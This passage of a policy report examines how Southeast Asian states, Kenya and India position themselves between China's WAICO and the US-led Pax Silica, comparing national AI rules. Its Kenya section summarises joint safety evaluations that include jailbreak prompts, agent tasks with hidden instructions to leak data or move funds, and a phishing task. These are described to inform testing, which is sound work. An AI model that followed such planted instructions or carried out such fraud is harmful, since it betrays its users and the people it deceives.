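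Some maps still show Vietnam outside the coalition because it signed two weeks later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Vietnam and Brunei signed on 31 July. Brunei sent a minister, while Vietnam signed through the chargé d'affaires at its Beijing embassy. The signatory's rank is weak evidence that Hanoi wanted to keep the event quiet, since Georgia and Tanzania signed through their ambassadors.

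Thailand came close to signing. Its prime minister spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference, praised China's role in digital technology and offered to cooperate on AI, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026, in Thai). But Thailand did not sign, unless it is the unidentified 38th signatory.

### Malaysia: access to both sets of chips

Malaysia has become one of Asia's main locations for data centres, mostly in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their demand for power and land, and much of the construction moved across the border. Customers include both American and Chinese companies. In 2024, Microsoft promised to invest $2.2 billion in Malaysia, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend about $2.1 billion on an AI hub there. Malaysia also ranks fourth in the world in net exports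 of AI-related hardware, according to IMF figures reported in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026).

Malaysia's government says it wants to keep buying from both sides. Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, told parliament in November 2025 that neutrality would give companies in Malaysia secure access to Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips (The Star, *Malaysia's neutral strategy enhances access to global AI chips, says Zafrul*, 2025). Noor (2025), in *When It Comes to Superpower Geopolitics, Malaysia Is Staunchly Nonpartisan*, sums up the policy as "and" rather than "or", and thinks that observers who saw a tilt towards China mistook the prime minister's public gestures for a change of position. Signing the WAICO agreement fits this policy, since Malaysia had already signed a trade agreement with Washington.

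Buying from both sides has been harder in practice. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would be the first country to deploy Huawei's Ascend servers on a national scale. A few days earlier the US Commerce Department had warned that using those chips anywhere might break American export controls. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) reported that the trade ministry quickly called the plan a private venture between Huawei and a local company, Skyvast, and not part of any agreement between governments.

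### Chip resale through Malaysia

American officials suspect that Chinese companies obtain restricted chips through Malaysia in two ways. In the first, a company orders servers for a Malaysian address and someone sends them on to China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's government said it did not know whether that was their final destination. In the second, a Chinese company rents chips that stay in Malaysia. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models on rented servers there.

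Malaysia has acted on the first route. Since July 2025 it has required anyone exporting American AI chips, or moving them through the country, to get a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The permit rule doesn't cover chip rental, which Washington's remote-access rule of November 2026 now restricts.

That rule's new licence requirement for chip shipments covers four ASEAN countries. Malaysia and Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement, Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and Thailand signed neither. The Star's *Post-Jensen Huang US chip curbs threaten South-East Asia’s AI boom* (2026) warned that tighter rules could stall the region's growth.

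### What Malaysia promised Washington

Presidents and prime ministers rarely sign trade agreements as one-sided as the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Donald Trump and Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It limited American tariffs on Malaysian goods and asked for a good deal in return. Three of its commitments bear on AI:

- Malaysia will cooperate in controlling trade in sensitive technology, align itself with American export controls, and stop its companies from supplying what those controls withhold.
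- If the United States restricts imports from a third country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia will adopt a measure of equivalent effect, or agree a timetable, where the two share the concern.
- Malaysia will consult the United States before it enters a digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests.

The first commitment is hard to reconcile with a policy of equal access to Huawei. If Malaysia aligned itself with every American export control, it would have to discourage its companies from using Ascend chips. Membership of WAICO doesn't obviously breach the agreement, because WAICO is a cooperation organisation, not a digital trade agreement, and doesn't require its members to buy anything. A procurement deal made through WAICO's matching platform could raise more doubt about Malaysia's compliance.

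Opposition politicians called the agreement a surrender of sovereignty, and the government replied that the security clause covers only shared concerns. Johari Abdul Ghani, who became trade minister in December 2025, said Malaysia could not reverse what it had signed but would try to renegotiate unfair provisions, according to The Vibes' *ART* (2025). Malaysia had less incentive to carry out the agreement after February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to limit.

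Anwar has since been blunter. After the November chip rule, he said that American curbs would not change relations with Beijing, that Malaysia was leaning to neither side, and that he generally found China easier to deal with, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). He also said that Malaysia would charge foreign investors for help protecting their supply chains: "You pay. We are getting smart as a business." A middle power with a useful location can do this, though the buyers who most need that location also need American chips.

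### Indonesia: nickel, China and a seat at the table

Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, a metal used in batteries and steel. It banned exports of the raw ore in 2020 so that companies would have to process it at home, and Chinese companies built most of the smelters. Pax Silica wants Indonesia's nickel, but Chinese companies controlled about three-quarters of the country's refining capacity, according to a 2025 estimate by C4ADS, a research group in Washington.

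President Prabowo Subianto told his cabinet on 13 July 2026 that Indonesia should join WAICO, and the coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed three days later, according to ANTARA. The stated reasons were mainly about status and development. ANTARA's *RI to participate in China's initiative AI cooperation, WAICO* quotes the claim that Indonesia would be "a principal actor, instead of a mere market" in the digital economy, and traces the decision to a 2022 digital cooperation agreement with China. Starr quotes a deputy minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, who expected "equitable technology transfer".

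The day after the signing, Airlangga said that Indonesia "remains involved" in Pax Silica, the American coalition, and that the two schemes were "not necessarily at odds" because they had different priorities (ANTARA, 2026). He was referring to talks, since Indonesia had not signed the Declaration. News of the American draft letter on exclusive membership came four weeks later, and signing both has probably become harder since.

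Indonesia signed its own reciprocal trade agreement with the United States on 19 February 2026, one day before the Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs. Under it, Indonesia agrees not to impose discriminatory taxes on American digital companies and to ease cross-border data flows. It must also consult Washington before entering digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests (Yuniar, 2026, *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*). Analysts told Yuniar that joining WAICO might test this agreement and limit Indonesia's access to American AI models.

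The second fear is plausible, but staying out of WAICO would not have removed it. In June 2026 Washington abruptly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, though it later reversed the decision. *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (Simanjuntak, 2026) reports that India, which had signed the Pax Silica Declaration four months earlier, asked for an assurance that access would not be restricted again. Indonesia's government could reasonably conclude that signing the declaration would not have protected it either.

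### Singapore: joining one side and talking to the other

Singapore's government estimates that the country makes about a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of its chipmaking equipment. Singapore needs both American technology and Chinese customers to sustain that industry. It also has a defence relationship with the United States, whose forces use its air and naval bases. Simanjuntak regards signing Pax Silica as a way for Singapore to balance an economy that leans towards China without giving up much.

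Singapore's own explanation is less strategic. In a parliamentary reply on 9 September 2026, the minister for digital development said that ASEAN had no position on either coalition, according to her ministry, MDDI (2026). She named a cyber dialogue with the United States and a digital policy dialogue with China, and said it was "less meaningful" to compare individual initiatives than to look at the whole relationship with each partner. She said Singapore would judge each body on its aims, its members' shared interests, and how it fits with what Singapore already does.

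Singapore is hedging. It loses nothing by leaving its invitation to WAICO open, and it has other ways to meet both sides, including joint tests of AI models with other governments. Accepting would add little, since Singapore hardly needs the training places, and after the draft letter, accepting might put its place in Pax Silica at risk. Refusing would annoy Beijing. Singapore will therefore most likely keep considering the invitation.

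The Philippines had a simpler decision. It is in a long dispute with China over the South China Sea, and it was offered the industrial zone at New Clark City, which a trade agreement could not easily provide. Simanjuntak thinks the zone explains why Manila signed while its neighbours settled for bilateral deals with Washington on minerals and tariffs.

### What the region's elites say about choosing

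The best evidence on attitudes comes from the annual State of Southeast Asia survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore. Respondents from government, business, universities, civil society and the media choose which power ASEAN should align with if it had to pick one. In 2024, with 1,994 respondents, China led the United States by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent. The United States led by 52.3 to 47.7 per cent in 2025, with 2,023 respondents.

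Country results vary far more than the regional average, and they are a poor match for coalition membership. In the 2026 edition, 76.8 per cent of Filipino respondents chose the United States, which fits their country's membership. But 66.3 per cent of Singaporean respondents chose China, up from 47.1 per cent a year before, although their government had just signed the American declaration. More than 70 per cent of Vietnamese respondents chose the United States in 2025, yet Vietnam joined WAICO the following year. Indonesia and Malaysia, where about seven in ten chose China in 2025, are the only large WAICO members in the region whose elites clearly agreed with the decision to join.

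The survey has about 2,000 respondents across eleven countries, an average of fewer than 200 in each, and the institute does not select them at random, so a shift of a few points means little. Simanjuntak goes too far in reading the Singaporean result as public opinion, because the survey covers professionals. Still, the 19-point swing is too large to dismiss, and she attributes part of it to anxiety about American tariffs. Respondents also had to choose a side to answer the question. When asked how ASEAN should respond to the rivalry, only about 8 per cent of respondents in the 2024 survey thought it had to pick one.

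NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) summarises reporting that Washington and Beijing had each spent months trying to draw governments into their own framework. Dylan Loh, a foreign-policy scholar at the university, thinks the pressure is old but the willingness to apply it in public is new. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) recalls that in January Jacob Helberg said of a "purity test" for partners that "you would quickly run out of friends". Seven months later, the draft letter took nearly the opposite position.

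ASEAN could try to bargain as a bloc. Its Digital Economy Framework Agreement is a binding treaty on digital trade whose negotiation ended in May 2026. Simanjuntak suggests that the agreement might provide common terms, such as advance notice before Washington restricts access to a model, but she doubts that this will work. The Philippines and Indonesia produce most of the region's critical minerals, so they have the most bargaining power and would also gain the most from separate deals.

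### What the ASEAN guide asks for

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* is the one AI standard that members of both coalitions share. Digital ministers endorsed it in Singapore in February 2024. It is mainly for companies that design or use AI. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, safety and accountability, and turns them into four tasks.

Under the guide, a company should first decide who inside it is responsible for AI. It should then estimate how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and choose the degree of human involvement to match. Where both are high, as in a medical diagnosis, a person should make the final decision. Where both are low, as in recommending a film, the system can run alone. In between, a person supervises and can step in. The third task is building and running the system, including checking the data,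 testing and monitoring. The last is to tell users that they are dealing with AI and give them a way to complain. A template at the back takes a company through the risk assessment question by question.

The guide is voluntary. No authority checks whether a company has done the assessment, and there is no penalty for ignoring the guide. ASEAN chose this approach partly with investment in mind. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN had sent a draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and that European officials had toured the region arguing for binding rules without much success.

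The guide is also a clear example of diffusion through a borrowed draft. Its four tasks follow the structure of Singapore's 2019 *Model AI Governance Framework*. Singapore hosted the meeting that endorsed the guide and had the most developed text in the region, so the other members did not have to write one. The same thing happened in January 2025, when ministers adopted a supplement on generative AI. Its nine areas match those in a framework Singapore had published the year before, and include testing, labelling AI-made content and, for the first time, reporting incidents.

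In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia had championed as chair, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). If the network gets staff and access to models, it could give the region a common test method. That would matter more than another set of principles, because the guide tells companies to test their systems but doesn't specify how.

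ASEAN has long accepted texts from both China and the United States without choosing between them. The Bennett School (2025), a policy school at Cambridge, reviewed 85 documents and found that ASEAN acknowledged China's Global AI Governance Initiative and also adopted a joint statement with the United States on safe AI. The school found no language about an AI race.

### Four countries' rules compared

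Vietnam went furthest beyond the guide, with Southeast Asia's first general AI law. In October 2025 its science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, promised a "human-centric, open, safe, sovereign" approach to AI, according to Xinhua's *Vietnam pledges to accelerate AI industry growth* (2025). The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December, two days before Pax Silica launched and more than seven months before Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement. The law took effect on 1 March 2026.

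The law requires providers to classify a system as high, medium or low risk before releasing it, and to notify the science ministry if the risk is high or medium. High-risk systems, which could seriously damage life, health, rights or national security, must pass a check against technical requirements called a conformity assessment. For some of them, an approved outside body must do the check. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance, so it is too early to know how strictly the ministry will enforce these rules.

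| | Coalition | High-risk systems | Serious AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide | Members of both | Companies assess risk themselves and set the level of human involvement | The 2025 supplement recommends reporting, with no deadline or penalty |
| Vietnam | WAICO | Binding: classification, notice to the ministry, conformity assessment | Binding: providers must notify the authorities and fix, suspend or withdraw the system |
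| Singapore | Pax Silica | Voluntary frameworks and a voluntary testing toolkit; binding rules only in some sectors, such as medical devices | No general duty |
| Malaysia | WAICO | Voluntary national guidelines from 2024 | No general duty in the guidelines |
| Indonesia | WAICO | A 2023 ministerial circular on ethics; newer guidelines still unfinished in July 2026 | No general duty in the circular |

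The table shows little relation between a country's coalition and how strict its AI rules are. The strictest country and two of the most permissive belong to WAICO, and Malaysia's approach is closer to that of Singapore, a Pax Silica member, than to Vietnam's. The Philippines, the other Pax Silica member, has had several AI bills before its Congress. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of its lower house, said that Manila would propose a legal framework for the whole region when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. The other members do not appear to have taken this up, but the plan suggests that Manila was not seeking light rules.

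Rules on personal data have converged much more. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam all require organisations to report serious data breaches within about three days, close to the 72-hour limit in the EU's 2016 data protection regulation. That regulation was the best-known model, companies that trade with Europe already had procedures to match, and neither coalition was involved. All four countries would therefore require a report if an AI system leaked patients' records, but only Vietnam would clearly require one if the system gave patients dangerous advice, unless a sector's own rules applied.

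### Coalition or domestic politics?

Domestic politics explains the differences better. Vietnam's Communist Party controls the legislature, so it can pass a long technical bill within months, and it already wants the state to supervise information. Singapore hosts the regional offices of many AI developers and prefers to influence them through tests and guidance, because it would lose a lot if a law drove them away. Malaysia and Indonesia have coalition governments and several ministries that claim authority over AI, and both have moved slowly.

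Even where national policies resemble the ASEAN guide, the guide may not be their source. Malaysia's 2024 guidelines have seven principles, as the ASEAN guide does, but most of them repeat Malaysia's AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025, which predates the guide. Vietnam's three risk levels draw more on the European model than on ASEAN's.

The timing leaves room for coalitions to influence national rules from now on. Malaysia said at Davos in January 2026 that its AI plans would need legislation and new institutions, according to Twentytwo13's *Davos 2026* (2026), and its digital ministry was then drafting an AI governance bill. Indonesia was finishing its ethics guidelines as it joined WAICO. Angga, the deputy minister, said in ANTARA's *Indonesia strengthens AI governance through waico membership* that membership would help align national AI governance with international best practice. Indonesia's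 guidelines are thus the first text in the region that might show WAICO's influence. A requirement like China's to test models on a fixed bank of questions would suggest influence from Shanghai, while a risk template like the one in the ASEAN guide would suggest influence from Singapore, which belongs to the other coalition.

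## Kenya: a WAICO member and the network that tests AI models

On the published lists, Kenya is the only country that has both signed the WAICO agreement and joined the testing network, a group of government institutes that jointly develop methods for evaluating AI models. It joined the network at its launch in November 2024 and signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. If safety practices spread between groups of states through shared members, Kenya is the most likely place to see it. There is no public evidence that this has happened yet, but WAICO has barely begun work.

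### Is Kenya still active?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named ten founding members in its mission statement of 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and the only one that was not rich.

The same ten, including Kenya's institute, were still members in the summer of 2026, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which describes a meeting of the network in Seoul. The last joint exercise Kenya's institute is known to have worked on took place in July 2025. The gap since then may not be Kenya's doing, since *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) had found no later exercises by any member as of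 October 2026. Around the Seoul meeting, the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on testing, but Kenya's apparently did not.

### Why the name no longer includes "safety"

The United States was the network's first chair. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift from "institutional safety frameworks" towards rigorous, comparable methods.

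Politics probably mattered too, although no member has said so. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* reports. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. In May 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, also removed the word from the name of its consortium of outside organisations and gave the group the added task of promoting American AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. The Trump administration associates "AI safety" with regulation, so a network that wanted to keep the Americans had good reason to find another word.

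The change could make the methods easier to export, because a government can adopt a way of measuring what a model does without accepting British or American views on which risks matter. That should suit WAICO, whose members insist on sovereignty. The drawback is that a health ministry using a neutral method still has to work out what to test for.

### What the network produces

The network publishes guidance and runs joint tests. In February 2026 it issued a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations, which the US agency NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. It completed its first full guide in time for the Seoul meeting.

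The guide is for outside organisations that test models, and its use is voluntary. It first covers the purpose of a test and the choice of tasks, then how to make results comparable by fixing the settings under which a model answers and the rules for scoring. It also covers elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a low score reflects the model's limits rather than poor testing. The last part is about keeping logs and finding errors.

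The French institute's paper is the most useful of the three for a country like Kenya because it offers guidance for evaluators with little time, computing power or expertise. It recommends first identifying which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then starting with light tests and going further only if these find something.

### The three joint exercises

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
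|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models as agents, and two others for cybersecurity |
| Size | Three sets of tasks, one of them in 14 languages | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, plus 119 cybersecurity tasks |
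| Kenya's recorded part | None | Scored and analysed the Swahili answers | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated, scored and analysed in Swahili; helped analyse the cybersecurity records |

Nine members took part in both later exercises: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States is not listed for either, although Adan and colleagues credit it with comments on the cybersecurity part of the language exercise.

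The language exercise tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in Farsi or Swahili. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes translated English prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the prompts on both models using Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. Another AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and native speakers checked its judgments.

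Averaged over the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Both did slightly worse outside English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category. In some languages, including Swahili, at least one model resisted only about half of the jailbreak attempts. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili, so a ministry choosing between them on their English results could easily pick the worse one.

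The agent exercise tested actions as well as answers. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave each agent simulated tools, such as ones for reading files or sending money. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to leak data or transfer funds. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could carry out carelessly, for instance by posting a password along with some tweets. To pass, an agent had to refuse the crime, ignore the hidden instruction or handle the innocent request safely.

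The better agent passed about 46 per cent of its tasks on average and the weaker one about 23 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, and Seah and colleagues treated the results as secondary to learning how to run such a test. Each model attempted the 156 tasks only once in each language, so a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Some failures also had mundane causes, such as a tool that did not recognise a translated name.

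The cybersecurity part was more controlled. Britain, the EU and Australia first ran the same tests with the same settings, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of task set affected the success rate far more than anything else. Running each task ten times instead of five barely reduced the uncertainty, so the next institute to run a similar test can use five runs and save half its computing budget.

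### Where scorers disagreed

In the language exercise, the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin. When they disagreed, the model had usually begun with a warning and then given harmful details, and the judge had accepted the warning. Disagreement exceeded 5 per cent in six languages, and Swahili was not one of them.

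In the agent exercise, disagreement was far higher, at 15 to 36 per cent for one judge and 23 to 41 per cent for the other. Telugu, Hindi and Swahili were the worst in most categories. For Swahili, the Kenyan team reported 37.7 and 41.6 per cent, slightly above the top of those ranges, so the two parts of the report evidently counted some tasks differently. The exercises used different judges and tasks, so they cannot be strictly compared, but a record of an agent's actions seems much harder to judge than a written answer. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless.

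People also scored similar answers differently. A model gave much the same reply in English and French when asked how a rogue agent had disabled copyright enforcement. The English reviewer thought the reply too general to help a criminal, while the French reviewer thought it detailed enough to act on. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they looked again. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer tested anything in Canada, where his copyright had expired.

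Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so the reviewers account for up to a fifth. If a national authority set a pass mark of, say, 90 per cent, a model's result would therefore depend on the authority's own staff as well as on the model's answers.

The institutes changed their methods between exercises. Japan had complained that reviewers could see the AI judge's verdict, so in the agent exercise Singapore kept the verdicts off the main scoring sheet. The organisers also used two judges instead of one and asked reviewers to record invented facts and faulty reasoning separately from unsafe behaviour. Methods spread through joint testing here, as one would hope, within a group whose members have agreed to do the same work.

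### Kenya's contribution

Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In the first, it scored the answers in Swahili and wrote the analysis. Its reviewers found that some models mixed Swahili with English, repeated the question back, or gave partial instructions for something illegal before saying it was illegal.

For the agent exercise, Kenya also wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools for them. In one, the agent had to pose as customer service for Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, and send a customer a false link for resetting the PIN of an M-Pesa mobile-money account. The tasks were then translated into the other languages. Canada's team found that both agents refused the Safaricom request in English but carried it out in Telugu. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced Safaricom with the Indian company Airtel. So a Kenyan idea of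 what to test for spread to other members of the network, although none of them belongs to WAICO.

In Swahili, the better agent passed 51 per cent of its tasks and the weaker one 20 per cent. When the user asked outright for something harmful, the two agents refused in only 23 per cent of cases overall. The weaker agent often switched to English partway through.

Kenya did not run the models, as far as the reports show. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. Adan and colleagues classified each institute's role in all three exercises and found that the leaders always ran the tests as well. Of the four other institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise, only Kenya's ran no tests. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not in itself give a country authority over it.

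This criticism is fair, but poverty is not the whole explanation, since Canada has no recorded model runs in any exercise either. Adan and colleagues also acknowledge that the reports can't show whether Kenya chose its role. Concentrating on the language, which the others could not supply, may have suited a small team.

The Swahili work is also narrow. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, praise Kenya's agent tests but warn against treating them as a general assessment of Swahili safety. Fraud by agents is a separate problem from harmful answers and jailbreaks, where they found a gap in the Swahili data. The language exercise did cover jailbreaks in Swahili, but only with prompts translated from English.

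### Why Kenya joined both

Kenya has publicly given its reasons for joining the network. Philip Thigo, the president's envoy on technology, said at the launch that it would help countries share knowledge and "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya's reasons for signing the WAICO agreement are less clear and best inferred from what the country needs.

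Kenya most needs money and equipment. The *Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030* (Government of Kenya, 2025) includes AI risk and safety mechanisms and standards for particular sectors, but in February 2026 the country had no dedicated AI law and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019. The strategy's larger aim is to turn Kenya from a consumer of AI into a net exporter, according to the International Science Council (2026), which adds that most of the country's AI research money still comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. Kenya therefore benefits from working with every partner that brings funds, training or computers.

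American companies offer cloud services and models. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a billion-dollar package for Kenya, built around a planned geothermal-powered data centre. President William Ruto said in June 2026 that Kenya was discussing an OpenAI training academy in Nairobi (Whitehead 2026, *Kenya in Talks With OpenAI to Bring First OpenAI Academy*).

China's contribution is older and more physical. Huawei built much of the national fibre network and equipped the state data centre at Konza, south of Nairobi, largely with Chinese loans. The agreement has few drawbacks for Kenya, and declining to sign it in Shanghai would have disappointed an important lender for no obvious benefit.

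Three days before the signing, *Kenya Meets US Embassy and AmCham Delegation on AI Cooperation* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Kenya wanted closer cooperation with the United States on AI. Signing does not seem to have deterred American partners. In September, Kenya agreed a five-year programme on AI and data with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*). Days later, it signed a declaration on responsible AI with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

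Washington also has less leverage over Kenya than over Kazakhstan. Kenya hasn't signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so it has no place there to lose, and it isn't one of the destinations for which American exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips.

Kenya also joins many other bodies. It signed a letter of intent on AI with India and Italy at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to NE Herald's *AI alliance unveiled* (2026), and it will host the next international summit on military uses of AI, the first in Africa. Kenya is certainly hedging, but nothing suggests that it wants weak rules. It volunteered to write fraud tests, which a state trying to avoid safety work would be unlikely to do.

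### Other links between WAICO and the network

Kenya is the only WAICO signatory in the network. China's own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, debuted in early 2025 and brings together several Chinese research institutions, but it is not a member. Australia ran the network's tests of models in Mandarin.

Singapore, which led more of the joint testing than any other member of the testing network except Britain, belongs to ASEAN alongside seven WAICO signatories. ASEAN's planned safety network could therefore bring the same methods to Malaysia or Vietnam without Kenya's help.

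The network and WAICO have more languages in common than members. The network already has test prompts in French, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Mandarin, each an official language of at least one WAICO state. Senegal, Cameroon, Togo and Congo could use the French set, and Brunei the Malay one.

### What would have to happen for the methods to reach WAICO

They would need training, and Kenya has few people who could provide it. Adan and colleagues credit the institute with a permanent team and a mandate of several years, which is more than most African projects have. But both reports name the same four Kenyans, who have experience translating, writing tasks and scoring, but no recorded experience of running a test from start to finish. WAICO lists training among its priorities, though no course on model evaluation has been announced, and WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described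 it.

Universities might do some of the teaching. JKUAT, a public university near Nairobi, became a founding member of a UN-supported network for AI training in July 2026. Members of what is probably the same network spoke at the Shanghai conference the day after the WAICO signing, according to Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026). However, the network's work may have nothing to do with testing models for safety.

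Simple tests are cheaper than they look. Repeating the agent exercise in one language with two models would take 312 runs and someone to read every record. The reading would probably cost more than the computing. Cybersecurity tests can cost much more. With 119 tasks, ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, testing one model at one setting could use nearly three billion tokens. Kenya's institute has no computing capacity of its own on record, and WAICO has published no budget.

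WAICO would also need a working group on testing, and none exists yet. The closest proposal is Tokayev's, made in Shanghai, for a permanent group of experts on standards. Kenya is not known to have supported it or made its own proposal.

Permission is the easiest condition to meet. The network's guide is public, and the prompts from the language exercise are publicly available in Moonshot's online repository. Kenya could pass on the ten fraud tasks it wrote itself, but Adan and colleagues found no documented right for it to rerun the wider agent exercise or reuse that exercise's materials. Members will probably hold back the most dangerous material. The Canadian institute's paper favours openness about methods but would withhold details of biological, chemical and cyber tests that could help an attacker.

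Because so much is public, WAICO could also adopt the network's methods without Kenya's involvement. Chinese engineers can download Moonshot as easily as Kenyan ones. A WAICO test that covers mobile-money fraud, or a WAICO scoring guide in Swahili that follows the one Kenya used, would be better evidence of Kenya's influence. Shared membership has not been enough to bring the network's methods into Pax Silica either. Seven of the network's ten members, counting the EU, have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but none of that coalition's three texts includes a method for testing models.

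The easiest way to start would be a Swahili test with Tanzania, which signed the WAICO agreement two weeks after Kenya, because the two countries share the language and the prompts already exist. Neither government is known to have suggested it.

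## India and the European Union: a pro-growth pledge and domestic AI rules

India and the European Union joined Pax Silica four months apart in 2026. They are more direct tests than Kenya of whether membership changes domestic rules, because the US government openly wants its partners to regulate AI lightly. India has no general AI law, while the EU has the strictest one in force, so any effect of membership should be easiest to see in the EU. The EU lightened its AI Act in July 2026, a month after the European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but the Commission had proposed the main changes in November 2025, before the coalition existed.

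### India's quarrel with Washington

India signed the pledge after a year of strained relations with the United States. In August 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. President Trump had also annoyed the Indian government by taking credit for ending its short conflict with Pakistan that May. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, argues that cooperation on technology continued despite these disputes because India needs American computing power and the United States wants Indian engineers, data and customers.

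India and the United States announced an interim trade deal in early February 2026. Its wording is unusually firm on rules of origin, which decide which country a product counts as coming from. These rules make it harder to route Chinese goods through India. According to *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), the two sides "will" set such rules, while other American deals only reserve the right to. Bhandari thinks the firm wording helped India look like a trustworthy partner.

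India took no part in the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025, even as a guest. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that Washington would invite it, and India signed on 20 February. The same day, the US Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs, which removed one of India's reasons for pleasing Washington.

Chips were a longer-lasting reason. India's subsidised public computing scheme runs on Nvidia and Google processors, as Bhandari points out, so India's middle-tier place in the 2025 chip rule had mattered. Google also plans to spend $15 billion on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Bhandari still expects India to guard against depending on the United States. He thinks that if India shut Chinese suppliers out of its AI industry, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

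### The pledge India made

On the last day of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi, India signed the Pax Silica Declaration and a bilateral addendum, the Joint Statement on the US–India AI Opportunity Partnership. Only the addendum deals with regulation.

In the addendum, the two governments "pledge to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes that advance technological innovation", according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. They want to leave behind "the paralysis of fear", and they describe failing to lead in AI, rather than the advance of AI itself, as a significant risk to the free world. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* repeated much of this wording in June, but in a weaker form. The 35 governments that signed it "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that promote innovation, and they do not mention fear. American officials had presumably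 found that other partners would not go as far as India.

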